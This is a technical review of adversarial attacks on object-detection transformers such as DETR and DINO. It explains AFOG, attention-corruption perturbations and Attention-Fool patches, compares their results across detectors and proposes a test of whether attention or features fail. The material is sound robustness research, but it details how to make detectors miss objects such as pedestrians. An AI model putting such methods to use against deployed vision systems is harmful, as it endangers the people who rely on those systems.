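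A weaker attack can make the same detector look robust. Nguyen and colleagues attacked DETR with EBAD, a method designed for groups of substitute models, using DETR itself as the substitute, ten iterations and a perturbation limit of 10/255. DETR's score fell by only 8 per cent, the smallest white-box drop among their seven detectors, and they counted it among the relatively robust models. Nazeri and colleagues' PGD attack cut DETR's score by at least 77 per cent. The two tests used different samples of COCO, but the difference in attacks probably explains most of such a large gap.

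### How AFOG updates the image

AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient) extends PGD by attacking boxes as well as labels and by learning a pixel weighting map along with the perturbation. Yahn and colleagues first run the detector on the clean image and keep every detection with a confidence above 0.5. They treat these detections as the correct answers, so the attack needs no human labels.

Let $J$ be the detector's error against these saved detections, with one part for the boxes and one for the labels. At iteration $k$, the attacked image is

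$$x_k=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x+A_k\odot P_k\right)$$

where $P$ is the perturbation, $A$ is the weighting map, $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel and $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ is the same projection as in PGD. $P$ starts as random noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and $A$ starts at 1 everywhere. The attacker then updates both:

$$P_{k+1}=P_k+\alpha_P\,\text{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial P_k}\right),\qquad A_{k+1}=A_k+\alpha_A\,\sigma\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial A_k}\right)$$

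The function $\sigma$ normalises the gradient, and $\alpha_A$ is 0.1. Yahn and colleagues run ten iterations with $\varepsilon=8/255$.

The chain rule shows what the map does. If $g$ is the gradient of the error with respect to one value in the attacked image, and the projection isn't active there, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial P}=A\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial A}=P\,g$$

As long as $A$ is positive, $A\,g$ has the same sign as $g$, so $P$ moves in the same direction as it would without the map. The map grows where the perturbation points in a direction that harms detection and shrinks where it points the opposite way. AFOG is therefore PGD with a learned scaling factor for each pixel.

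Take again a red value of 120, which the budget keeps between 112 and 128. Suppose that $P$ starts at 5, that brightening the pixel always raises the error, and that the normalised gradient for $A$ is 1. With a step of 2 levels, which Jayasundara and colleagues used when they followed AFOG's set-up, the first iterations go as follows:

| Updates | $P$ | $A$ | $A\times P$ | Value with the map | Value with plain PGD |
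|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 125 | 125 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 127.7 | 127 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 128 | 128 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.3 | 14.3 | 128 | 128 |

After two updates, the multiplication would raise the value to 130.8, but the projection cuts it to 128. The projection always comes after the multiplication, so the perturbation stays within the budget whatever the map's weights are. The map adds 0.7 of a level to this pixel for one iteration and nothing afterwards. Its lasting effect must come from pixels that stay below the limit, where changing the weight still changes the image.

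The pseudocode doesn't clip $P$ itself, which could be a small disadvantage. In the example, $P$ keeps growing after the image has reached its limit. If the gradient then changes direction, AFOG first has to undo this surplus, while plain PGD can move the pixel back at once.

The formulas above and Yahn and colleagues' equations add the gradient, but their pseudocode subtracts it. Either sign can be right, because they define the attack loss as the detector's response to the clean image minus its response to the attacked image, without stating exactly what the response is. If it is the confidence in the saved detections, the difference grows as the attack succeeds, so the attacker should add the gradient. If it is the detector's training loss, the difference shrinks, so the attacker should subtract the gradient. Using the wrong sign for either definition would improve the detections. The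 mismatch remains in the final conference version, but the large drops in accuracy suggest that the error is in the notation, not the code.

Two variants are designed to cause specific kinds of failure. AFOG-V, the vanishing variant, replaces the saved detections with an empty list and lowers the error against that list, which pushes the detector towards reporting nothing. AFOG-F, the fabrication variant, drops the 0.5 threshold and keeps all the detector's guesses. It sets the confidence of each guess to 1 and lowers the error against this list, so that the detector reports boxes it would normally reject.

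### Results on twelve detectors

Yahn and colleagues tested all three attacks on twelve detectors. In the table, an asterisk marks models that combine the named backbone with DINO.

| Model | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F | Parameters (millions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 40 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 76 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 40 |
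| R50* | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 48 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 48 |
| ViTDet* | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 108 |
| ConvNeXt* | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 219 |
| Swin-L* | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 217 |
| InternImage* | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 241 |
| FocalNet* | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 229 |
| EVA* | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 1,037 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 219 |

Yahn and colleagues report testing on 5,000 images from COCO's "test-dev" split. They probably used the validation set, which has exactly 5,000 images and public annotations, whereas COCO's organisers withhold the annotations for test-dev. Jayasundara and colleagues, who compare their results directly with AFOG's, used the validation set.

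Detection collapses both in the two DETR models, which use dense attention in the encoder, and in the seven DINO models, which use deformable attention. The backbones also vary widely and include ConvNeXt and InternImage, which are convolutional, and FocalNet, which replaces self-attention with a different operation. An attack guided by detection errors doesn't have to target a specific one of these components.

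DETA and AlignDETR seem to resist generic AFOG, keeping 41 and 35 per cent of their clean scores. The backbone is unlikely to be the reason, because DETA uses the same Swin-L backbone as a DINO model that keeps only 13 per cent, and AlignDETR uses the same ResNet-50 backbone as the R50 model, which keeps 11 per cent. DETA and AlignDETR differ from DINO in how they match predictions to objects or score them in training, which may make AFOG's loss less useful to the attacker. Neither model resists AFOG-V, which uses a different objective and reduces DETA's score to 3.7 and AlignDETR's to 1.6.

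AFOG-V beats the generic attack on every model except DETR-R50, and AFOG-F beats it on seven of the twelve. The generic attack's score is therefore often a poor estimate of the worst case, even with the same budget and number of iterations. AFOG-V may be stronger because its goal is simpler: an empty list doesn't require the attacker to match predictions to particular objects.

Model size doesn't predict robustness well either. EVA, the largest model, keeps 20 per cent of its score under AFOG, compared with 10 per cent for DETR-R50. But under AFOG-V, EVA keeps 7 per cent and DETR-R50 keeps 11. These models also differ in architecture and training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

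In their introduction, Yahn and colleagues report that their attacks reduce mAP by up to 37.8 times. This figure comes from AFOG-F on AlignDETR, where mAP fell from 51.4 to 1.36. Generic AFOG reduces mAP by between 2.5 and about 14 times. AFOG-V exceeded the 37.8 figure on ViTDet, where it cut mAP from 54.9 to 0.9, or about 60 times. These ratios are unstable when the remaining mAP is near zero, because a difference of half a point can double them, so the remaining mAP is more informative.

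On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, ten iterations took 1.45 seconds per image for DETR-R50, 7.1 seconds for Swin-L and 54 seconds for EVA. These speeds are fast enough to attack stored photographs, but far too slow to compute a new perturbation for every frame of live video on the same hardware.

### How much the weighting map adds

Random noise of this size does little damage. When Jayasundara and colleagues added random changes of up to 8/255 to the COCO images, DETR-R50 still scored 39.9 and the Swin-L model 56.2. AFOG does its damage by choosing the direction of each change, as plain PGD also does.

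Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG with and without the map to isolate its contribution. The map improved the attack by 15.1 per cent on average across the detectors, and by 30.6 per cent on InternImage, the largest gain. These are relative differences in adversarial mAP, so they amount to few points when the score is already low. If the 30.6 per cent reduction is measured relative to the attack without the map, InternImage would have scored about 10.5 without it and 7.3 with it. PGD with the same losses would then account for about 46 of the 50 points that InternImage lost. On DETR-R50, an average gain would lower mAP from about 4.8 to 4.1.

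The map therefore seems to be a modest refinement of an attack that already works. It mostly changes how quickly pixels approach the limit, so plain PGD with a better step size or a few more iterations might achieve some of the same improvement, but the ablation doesn't test this. Yahn and colleagues also chose the map's learning rate of 0.1 because it worked best on three of the detectors, which gives AFOG a slight advantage over a baseline without this tuning.

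Results from Nazeri and colleagues allow a rough outside check on how much the map contributes. Their better PGD setting, with a slightly larger budget and the same number of iterations, left DETR-R50 at 7.0, compared with 4.1 for AFOG. If AFOG would score about 4.8 without the map, the map accounts for only about 0.7 of that 2.9-point gap. The rest may come from the addition of box errors, the step size or the implementation.

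### Comparisons with other attacks

Yahn and colleagues compare AFOG with eleven earlier attacks and report that AFOG performs best on both DETR-R50 and Swin-L. They took the other attacks' scores from earlier publications, which used different perturbation budgets, numbers of iterations and levels of access to the victim model.

The claim that AFOG outperforms existing attacks by up to 83 per cent comes from the results on Swin-L, where AFOG lowers the detector's score to 7.3 and the next best attack, GHFD, lowers it to 42.3. AFOG uses the victim's own gradients, whereas GHFD computes its perturbation on a convolutional detector, Faster R-CNN, and transfers it to the victim. Most of the gap could reflect this difference in access. GHFD also had twice the budget and five times as many iterations, so the comparison isn't fair to either attack.

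On DETR-R50, the closest rival is GARSDC, which reached 6.0 with a budget of 0.05 but needed more than 3,000 iterations. AFOG reached 4.1 in ten iterations with a budget of 0.031, though again with direct access to the victim's gradients. Attention-Fool, which scored 21.0, changes only a visible patch. Yahn and colleagues classify two other rivals, EBAD and OATB, as attacks on the victim itself, although the titles of both original papers describe them as black-box attacks. They classify EBAD this way because it needs the victim's loss. They took its score of 34.9 from Nguyen and colleagues, who attacked DETR on a random sample of 500 images.

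None of the eleven competing methods is ordinary PGD with full access to the same detectors, which would be the most useful comparison. The ablation partly makes up for this omission, and the advantage there is much smaller than 83 per cent.

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that a lack of standardised evaluation has held back progress on defences. Nguyen and colleagues list differences in detectors, datasets, metrics and attack settings that make published scores hard to compare. Even a detector's name doesn't identify exactly which model a researcher attacked, because software libraries supply different trained weights for the same architecture and sometimes update them.

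### Convolutional detectors

Yahn and colleagues also tested AFOG on three older convolutional models, using the 20-category PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. They compared it with TOG, an earlier gradient attack with the same limit of 8/255. The table also gives the structural similarity index (SSIM) between the clean and attacked images, which is 1 when they are identical.

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP under TOG | mAP under AFOG | SSIM, TOG | SSIM, AFOG |
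|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 2.28 | 0.875 | 0.801 |
| SSD-300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.64 | 2.38 | 0.862 | 0.788 |

The AFOG paper's text gives 2.62 for YOLOv3 and 2.07 for Faster R-CNN, and the final version still has both discrepancies. They don't change which attack does better on either detector. TOG was also faster on all three detectors. On YOLOv3, for example, it took 0.98 seconds against 1.31.

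TOG's scores come from its original publication, but Nguyen and colleagues got much weaker results when they rewrote TOG for a different software library. Even with a limit of 10/255, their version left Faster R-CNN at 25.8 and YOLOv3 at 21.7 on COCO. They warn that their code may differ from the original, and they also used a different dataset and different trained weights. AFOG's lead over TOG on Faster R-CNN is smaller than the uncertainty that such differences create.

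These results don't show whether transformers are more or less robust than convolutional detectors. The convolutional models score lower under attack than most of the transformers do under generic AFOG, but the datasets differ, and mAP on VOC traditionally uses a single overlap threshold of 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues did test both kinds on the same images with EBAD. In the white-box setting, the scores of the five convolutional detectors fell by 17 to 43 per cent, and DETR's fell by 8 per cent. However, EBAD was too weak against DETR to answer the question, since PGD and AFOG both bring DETR's score close to zero.

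### How visible the perturbations are

Yahn and colleagues describe AFOG's perturbations as visually imperceptible, based on distortion measures and example images rather than tests on human viewers. On the twelve transformers, AFOG changes about 97 per cent of the pixels, and the average SSIM ranges from 0.81 to 0.87. These values are weak support for calling the changes imperceptible, though they don't prove that people would notice them. A change of eight levels may show up as faint grain in smooth areas such as sky.

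The map may shift strength between regions, but it doesn't confine the perturbation to a few vulnerable ones. The average change is about 0.017, or 4.4 levels out of a possible 8. The random noise at the start of the attack already averages 4 levels, so AFOG ends with a perturbation of similar size that still covers nearly the whole image.

Some older attacks left the image much closer to the original than AFOG did. In AFOG's own comparison on Faster R-CNN, DAG reduced mAP to 3.56, nearly as low as AFOG's 2.38, with an SSIM of 0.999 compared with 0.788. DAG also had a smaller maximum change, 0.024 compared with 0.031, and altered only about half of the pixels. However, it took almost four times as long as AFOG and transfers poorly to detection transformers.

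## Experiments that target the encoder's attention directly

Jayasundara and colleagues optimised the perturbation to corrupt the encoder's attention and left the detection error out of the objective. Attacks that follow the gradient of a detection error change the attention mostly as a side effect. With the same perturbation budget and number of iterations as AFOG, their attack lowers the mAP of DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 0.97, and that of DINO with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 1.44. No variant of AFOG lowered either model's mAP as far. However, a change to the pixels can only reach the attention through the backbone, so it may also damage the image features, and the published experiments don't separate the two effects.

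### How the attack works

The attacker first runs the detector on the clean image and keeps the bounding box of every detection with a confidence above 0.5. All tokens inside one of these boxes become object tokens. In the earlier example photograph, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a pedestrian in a box 160 pixels wide and 320 high accounts for 50 of the 1,000 tokens.

Each object token has a row of 1,000 attention logits in each of the eight heads. The attacker records these rows at one encoder layer, usually the last, and turns each into a corrupted target row by a simple rule. The targets then stay fixed while PGD minimises

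$$\frac{1}{n_h\,|\mathcal O|\,S}\sum_{m=1}^{n_h}\sum_{t\in\mathcal O}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(Z^{(m)}_{ts}(x+\delta)-Z^{\star(m)}_{ts}\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal O$ is the set of object tokens, $n_h$ is the number of heads and $S$ is the number of tokens. $Z^{(m)}_{ts}(x+\delta)$ is the logit from token $t$ to token $s$ in head $m$ on the attacked image, and $Z^{\star(m)}_{ts}$ is its target. For the pedestrian alone, the sum covers 400,000 logits.

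The attack uses the detector's output only to choose the object tokens at the start. The loss excludes the attention rows of background tokens, but these tokens still affect it as keys in the object tokens' rows.

This loss is stricter than necessary because it also penalises uniform shifts of a row, which don't affect the attention weights. A row of (7, 7, 7, 7) already spreads attention evenly, yet its mean squared distance from a target of four zeros is 49. Part of the optimisation may therefore change the tokens without affecting the attention.

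### Four corrupted targets

Jayasundara and colleagues designed four rules that each destroy a different property of the row. The table shows them applied to a row with only four keys.

| Target | Logits | Attention weights | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean row) | 4, 1, 0, −1 | 0.93, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | – |
| Dispersion | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Concentration |
| Re-ranking | 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0.00, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 | Order of the keys |
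| Peak-suppression | −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | The main peak |
| Permutation (one example) | 0, −1, 4, 1 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.93, 0.05 | Match between weights and keys |

Dispersion sets every logit to zero. If the attacker reached this target exactly, every object token would receive the same average of all the values in the image. Re-ranking subtracts each logit from the largest one in the row, so the most attended key becomes the least attended. Peak-suppression gives the largest logit to the key that had the smallest and sets all the others to the row's minimum. Permutation shuffles the logits at random, which keeps the shape of the distribution but moves the peak to an unrelated key.

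The small example exaggerates how sharp some of these targets are. In a row of 1,000 keys, a key whose logit is 5 higher than all the others would get only about 13 per cent of the attention, compared with 98 per cent in the example. Peak-suppression may therefore look a lot like dispersion when the clean row has no very high peak.

The targets also differ in how far the logits have to move. In the example, the mean squared distance from the clean row is 4.5 for dispersion, 10 for this permutation, about 14 for peak-suppression and 18 for re-ranking. This may be one reason dispersion works best on DETR, but distance can't be the whole explanation, because re-ranking works best on DINO.

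Zheng, Li and Liu, in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, attacked image classifiers with an objective similar to dispersion. Their attack, A-SAGE, maximises the entropy of the attention weights in all layers, which also pushes the weights towards equality. But it adds a classification loss and a term that distorts the model's explanation heatmaps, so its success can't be credited to the attention term alone.

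For deformable attention, Jayasundara and colleagues apply the same four rules to the logits of the sampling points. With default settings, each head has a row of 16 logits instead of 1,000. The objective has no term for the sampling points' positions, but these can still shift because the model computes them from the same token as the logits.

### Results on eight detectors

The next table shows the results for dispersion, the only target that Jayasundara and colleagues tested on all eight models. An asterisk marks DINO models. The AFOG scores come from Yahn and colleagues and include AFOG-V, the variant that pushes the detector towards outputting no detections.

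| Model | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| R50* | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| ConvNeXt* | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| Swin-L* | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| InternImage* | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| FocalNet* | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| EVA* | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Dispersion leaves the two DETR models, which use dense attention in the encoder, with less than a quarter of the mAP that AFOG leaves. Its advantage on the DINO models is smaller and less consistent. It barely improves on AFOG for EVA and is slightly worse for ConvNeXt.

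Jayasundara and colleagues compare their dispersion attack only with generic AFOG. AFOG-V beats dispersion on all six DINO models, lowering the average score to 2.5, compared with 5.7 under dispersion. With the same budget, AFOG-V lowers EVA's score to 4.1, so EVA's score of 11.56 under dispersion reflects a weak attack more than a robust model.

The result of 1.44 on Swin-L comes from re-ranking, the best of the four targets on that model. If we also use AFOG's best variant, the gap shrinks from 5.9 points to 1. Re-ranking might do better than dispersion on the other DINO models too, but Jayasundara and colleagues report re-ranking results only for Swin-L.

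Their eight models also leave out AlignDETR and DETA, the two detectors that held up best against generic AFOG. If those two resist AFOG because of how they match or score predictions in training, an attack that ignores the detection loss might still work. Testing such an attack on both detectors would help explain their apparent robustness.

The four targets compare as follows on the two main models:

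| Model | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Peak-suppression | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.48 | 2.58 |
| DINO with Swin-L | 4.73 | 1.44 | 1.59 | 9.22 |

All four beat AFOG on DETR-R50. On DINO, permutation does worse than AFOG, which leaves 7.3. Random shuffling may give neighbouring tokens conflicting targets, so no single change to their shared pixels can satisfy them all. That wouldn't explain why permutation still works well on DETR, though.

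An attack can do better by ignoring the detector's output, probably because the detection loss gives a poorer signal. That loss depends on a small number of predictions, and its gradient has to pass through the decoder. The attention objective gives the attacker hundreds of thousands of separate targets, and the gradient for each logit stays large until that logit gets close to its target.

### Layers, logits and attack strength

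Jayasundara and colleagues also varied the design of the attack on DETR-R50. When they applied dispersion to one encoder layer at a time, the last layer was by far the best choice:

| Targeted layer | Adversarial mAP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 4.61 |
| 3 | 7.36 |
| 4 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 2.57 |
| 6 | 0.97 |
| All six | 1.03 |

They attribute this to the last layer's direct connection to the decoder. Another possible reason is that a perturbation aimed at the last layer passes through every earlier layer, so small pixel changes can grow along the way and the attack can change the tokens at any layer. Attacking all six layers together brought no further gain.

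Attacks were much stronger when the objective was defined on logits rather than attention weights. With dispersion, mAP fell to 0.97 using logits and 7.96 using weights. With re-ranking, it fell to 1.28 and 7.45. This fits the earlier analysis of softmax saturation, which makes the gradient through the weights very small. But the logit objective also acts more directly on the queries and keys, and therefore on the tokens behind them, so its advantage doesn't prove that it corrupts the attention more thoroughly.

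With a quarter of the budget, or with half the iterations, the attack did more damage to DETR-R50 than AFOG did at full strength. A quarter of the budget is 2/255, so a red value of 120 can only move between 118 and 122. In the pictures of the last layer's attention, the map becomes flat within a few iterations. Dispersion optimises for flat attention, so this confirms that the optimisation works but doesn't show why the detections disappear.

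### Whether attention or features fail

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself. They argue that four very different corruptions all make detection collapse, while random noise of the same size barely affects it. Their diagram of the attack shows new logit rows for the object tokens and unchanged value vectors for every token.

A real perturbation can't keep the values unchanged like this, because queries, keys and values are all computed from the same tokens. In DETR, the value matrices of the eight heads together form a 256-by-256 matrix, so any change to a token changes its values unless that matrix is singular. The perturbed token also reaches the decoder through the residual connection, which bypasses the attention.

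The success of attacks on four different targets is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. All four attacks push the same backbone features far from their clean state, and this shared side effect could be ruining detection. The random-noise control doesn't rule this out, because random noise barely disturbs the features either. A better control would run the same PGD loop against something other than attention, such as the value vectors or the backbone's output. *V-Attack* (2025) targets value vectors in vision-language models, which suggests that such an attack is practical.

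*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) makes a comparison of this kind on general-purpose vision transformers. It tests two whole-image attacks, one that pushes the last layer's attention weights away from their clean pattern and one that does the same to the final features, or embeddings. On a model that labels every pixel of an image, the attention attack lowered the overlap score from 0.420 to 0.008, and the feature attack lowered it to 0.026. The feature attack was more effective on classification, where it fooled one model on 97.9 per cent of images, compared with 86.4 per cent for the attention attack.

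Silva and colleagues suggest that attention matters more in tasks that depend on spatial relations. Detection is such a task, so this somewhat supports the attention explanation. But their attention attack also has to act through the features, so it shows which objective works better without identifying which part of the model fails.

#### Evidence from damaged encoders

Experiments can also damage the encoder directly and leave the image unchanged. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) set randomly chosen parts of the query, key and value matrices to zero in trained detectors. They scored the fit of the boxes and the accuracy of the labels, each from 0 to 100.

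In DETR, zeroing half of these weights in all six encoder layers lowered the box score by 39 points and the label score by 29. Deformable DETR lost about half as much, and DINO lost very little. Damaging a single layer had a much smaller effect. Zeroing 30 per cent of the weights in one DETR encoder layer changed the label score by about one point at most, although the boxes got worse when the damage was in a later layer. Damage to any single layer barely affected DINO.

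An attack on the last layer's attention alone removes almost all of the mAP, which is surprising because a single layer seems to matter so little. The natural explanation is that the attack also damages other things, but the two experiments also differ in important ways. Random zeroing is milder than deliberately corrupting every object row. The label score leaves out unmatched detections, while mAP counts missed objects as failures. For DINO, Hütten and colleagues also left the parts that predict sampling positions and attention weights to future work, and the attack targets those attention weights.

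The version of DETR that Carion and colleagues trained without encoder layers supports the same conclusion. It still scored 36.7, so the backbone's features contain most of the information that detection needs. But that model's decoder was trained without an encoder. The decoder in an attacked DETR was trained on normal encoder output, so it may fail when it gets something else.

#### Why the doubt is greater for DINO

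In deformable attention, the logits are a linear function of the token's own vector. With default settings, a 256-dimensional token produces 128 logits. An attacker who sets all 128 logits to chosen values controls up to half of the token's dimensions, so the attack is close to an ordinary attack on features.

The dispersion target is also fairly mild here. It gives equal weight to 16 sampling points that the model predicts, many of which probably lie on or near the object. Averaging the values sampled at those points in one layer seems unlikely to explain why dispersion destroys more than 90 per cent of the mAP on Swin-L. Shifted sampling points or damaged features seem at least as likely to be responsible.

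The case that attention is the weak point is stronger for DETR, where damage to the encoder does real harm and the attack has its clearest lead over AFOG. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) also identifies attention as the cause of image classifiers' vulnerability to visible patches. Its analysis measures how far a token moves when attacked attention weights replace the clean ones, but it uses the same features in both cases, which assumes that the attack leaves the features unchanged.

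In the paper's experiment, dividing the logits by a number above 1, which spreads the attention more evenly, made the classifiers more robust with little loss of clean accuracy. But this smoothing might do much less against a perturbation of the whole image. Such a perturbation changes every token directly, while a patch changes only a few and can affect the rest only through attention.

### The missing test

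The two explanations lead to different defences. Stabilising attention should preserve many of the detections if the attention fails, but it would leave the detector vulnerable if the features fail.

Let $A$ and $V$ be the attention weights and values on the clean image, and $A'$ and $V'$ those on the attacked image. The change in the output of one head is then

$$A'V'-AV=(A'-A)V+A(V'-V)+(A'-A)(V'-V)$$

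The first term is the damage from attention alone, the second is the damage from the values alone, and the third exists only when both change. The published experiments measure detection with both clean or both attacked. Two combinations are missing, shown here for dispersion on DETR-R50:

| | Clean features | Attacked features |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean attention** | 42.1 | Not measured |
| **Attacked attention** | Not measured | 0.97 |

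To fill in the top right cell, a researcher would save the attention weights of all six encoder layers on the clean image. They would then run the attacked image through the detector, replacing its attention weights with the saved ones in every layer and computing everything else as usual. If mAP returned to nearly 42, the failure would depend on the corrupted attention. If it stayed near 1, the damaged features alone would be enough to cause the failure.

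The bottom left cell needs the reverse swap, which imposes attention weights from the attacked image on the clean one. A low score would show that corrupted attention alone is enough to harm detection. A simple version for dispersion requires no attack. The researcher could give the object tokens equal weights in the last layer on clean images and measure mAP.

If both unknown scores turn out low, either kind of damage is enough to make detection fail. If both are high, detection fails only when the two are combined. Running the same swaps on AFOG's images would also show whether the two attacks work differently. If the attention attack does its damage through attention, restoring the clean attention weights should recover more of the lost mAP than it does for AFOG. On DINO, the test would have to restore the sampling points along with their weights.

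The test would need little memory. For the example photograph, the six layers' 48 million attention weights take up about 190 megabytes at four bytes each, and the researcher can delete them before processing the next image. Other work on transformers has used both kinds of intervention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), a study of tokens that attract large amounts of attention, replaces the value at such a token while preserving the attention weights, and separately removes attention to the token while leaving the values unchanged.

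Results from other kinds of model are mixed and don't show what would happen in a detector. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that strengthening the attention that an attack had suppressed in a vision-language model, without changing the attacked image, cut the attack's success rate from 88 to 26 per cent. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) studied robot-control models with faulty cameras and no attacker. Some of these models had learned in training to cope with the faults, but adjusting another model's attention to match theirs did not make it equally robust.

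No study published by November 2026 appears to have restored clean attention in an attacked detection transformer. Jayasundara and colleagues leave it to future work to find the underlying cause of the vulnerability and determine how corrupted attention affects the detector's predictions.

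## Experiments with visible patches that capture attention

A patch attack changes a small area of the image with no limit on the pixel values, whereas a whole-image perturbation changes almost every pixel slightly. Even a patch far from the objects can stop a detection transformer from finding them, because attention lets the patch affect how the model processes the rest of the image. In the strongest result on DETR, a 64×64-pixel patch near a corner lowered mAP from 54.41 to 2.05.

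The attacker can choose any pixel values within the patch, which amounts to a perturbation budget of 127.5/255 around mid-grey, about 16 times the usual 8/255. In the earlier example photograph of 800 by 1,280 pixels, a 64×64 patch covers 0.4 per cent of the image, the area of four of the 1,000 tokens. The backbone spreads the patch's effect to some neighbouring tokens, but most tokens enter the encoder almost unchanged. To damage the whole scene, the attacker has to make those tokens take in information from the patch.

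### Drawing dense attention to one token

Attention-Fool, the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, does this with the objective described earlier, the average logit between all queries and one key under the patch. For DETR, they maximise $\max_h L_h$, where $L_h$ is this average in head $h$ of the first encoder layer. On image classifiers they combined the heads with a smooth maximum, but here they use the ordinary maximum, so each optimisation step targets only the head where $L_h is already highest.

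They suspected that the first layer is especially brittle, but they published no comparison with DETR's other layers. The whole-image attack by Jayasundara and colleagues worked best on the last layer, but a remote patch may work better on the first. In the first layer, the attacker only has to move one key, while the queries from the rest of the image stay nearly the same. Any object token that takes in the patch's value then carries it through five more layers.

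The full attack combines this term with a detection loss that pushes every prediction towards "no object". Lovisotto and colleagues tested it on 100 COCO validation images, rescaled to 800 pixels on the shorter side. They centred the patch 80 pixels across and 80 pixels down from the top left corner and optimised a new patch for each image with 1,000 steps of PGD. The target was a single token out of at least 625, or at least 2,500 in the DC5 models, which have a finer grid. To measure damage to the rest of the scene, they excluded any predicted or true box if the patch covered more than half of it.

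The table gives the mAP for each patch size and objective.

| Patch | Objective | R50 | DC5-R50 | R101 | DC5-R101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| 64×64 | Detection loss | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
| 64×64 | Both | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |
| 64×64 | Attention only | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |
| 56×56 | Detection loss | 37.74 | 24.13 | 32.06 | 38.28 |
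| 56×56 | Both | 28.19 | 14.68 | 3.30 | 6.82 |
| 56×56 | Attention only | 38.14 | 20.18 | 5.60 | 14.27 |
| 48×48 | Detection loss | 42.08 | 27.69 | 37.89 | 41.32 |
| 48×48 | Both | 34.88 | 18.94 | 9.80 | 17.05 |
| 48×48 | Attention only | 42.19 | 32.60 | 12.85 | 17.55 |

Adding the attention term strengthened the attack in all twelve comparisons, by 7 to 31 points. The attention term alone beat the detection loss in nine of them, and on R101 with the largest patch, adding the detection loss to it gave no further gain. The three exceptions were all ResNet-50 models with smaller patches. This may be why Yahn and colleagues describe the attack as inconsistent on that backbone, although the combined objective helped there at every patch size.

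With the largest patch, R50 keeps 40 per cent of its clean score and R101 only 4 per cent. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but they tested only two backbone sizes and one trained model per configuration, so the difference could come from variation between training runs. The finer DC5 grid makes the combined attack stronger on R50 but weaker on R101.

These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the whole-image attacks. The clean scores are 11 to 12 points higher than those reported by Nazeri and colleagues and by Yahn and colleagues for the same kinds of model, probably because the sample is so small. Jayasundara and colleagues compare attacks on DETR-R50 and list Attention-Fool at 21.0, next to 0.97 for their own attack. But the 21.0 was a drop from a clean score of 53.0, not 42.1, and it comes from the model on which Attention-Fool was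 weakest. They also list 10 to 150 iterations for Attention-Fool, but the DETR experiment used 1,000.

#### Replacing the captured token

It is unclear whether whole-image attacks make detection fail by corrupting the attention or by damaging the features. The cause is clearer for patches. Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the targeted cell of the backbone's feature map with the same cell from the clean image and left the rest of the attacked features unchanged. The table shows mAP before and after this replacement for the 64×64 patches.

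| Objective | R50 | DC5-R50 | R101 | DC5-R101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection loss | 34.9 → 39.0 | 17.7 → 17.5 | 31.8 → 33.4 | 34.7 → 35.7 |
| Both | 21.0 → 51.9 | 7.3 → 52.9 | 2.1 → 48.9 | 4.2 → 56.6 |
| Attention only | 29.5 → 52.1 | 15.0 → 53.5 | 2.1 → 50.7 | 10.2 → 57.1 |

Replacing one token out of hundreds or thousands undoes nearly all the damage from Attention-Fool but hardly any from an ordinary patch. Attention-Fool therefore depends on the token it targets, while the ordinary patch must work through several. R101 recovers most of its score even though the other tokens altered by the patch remain in place. This counts against the explanation that R101 is weak because its deeper backbone spreads the patch's effect over a wider area.

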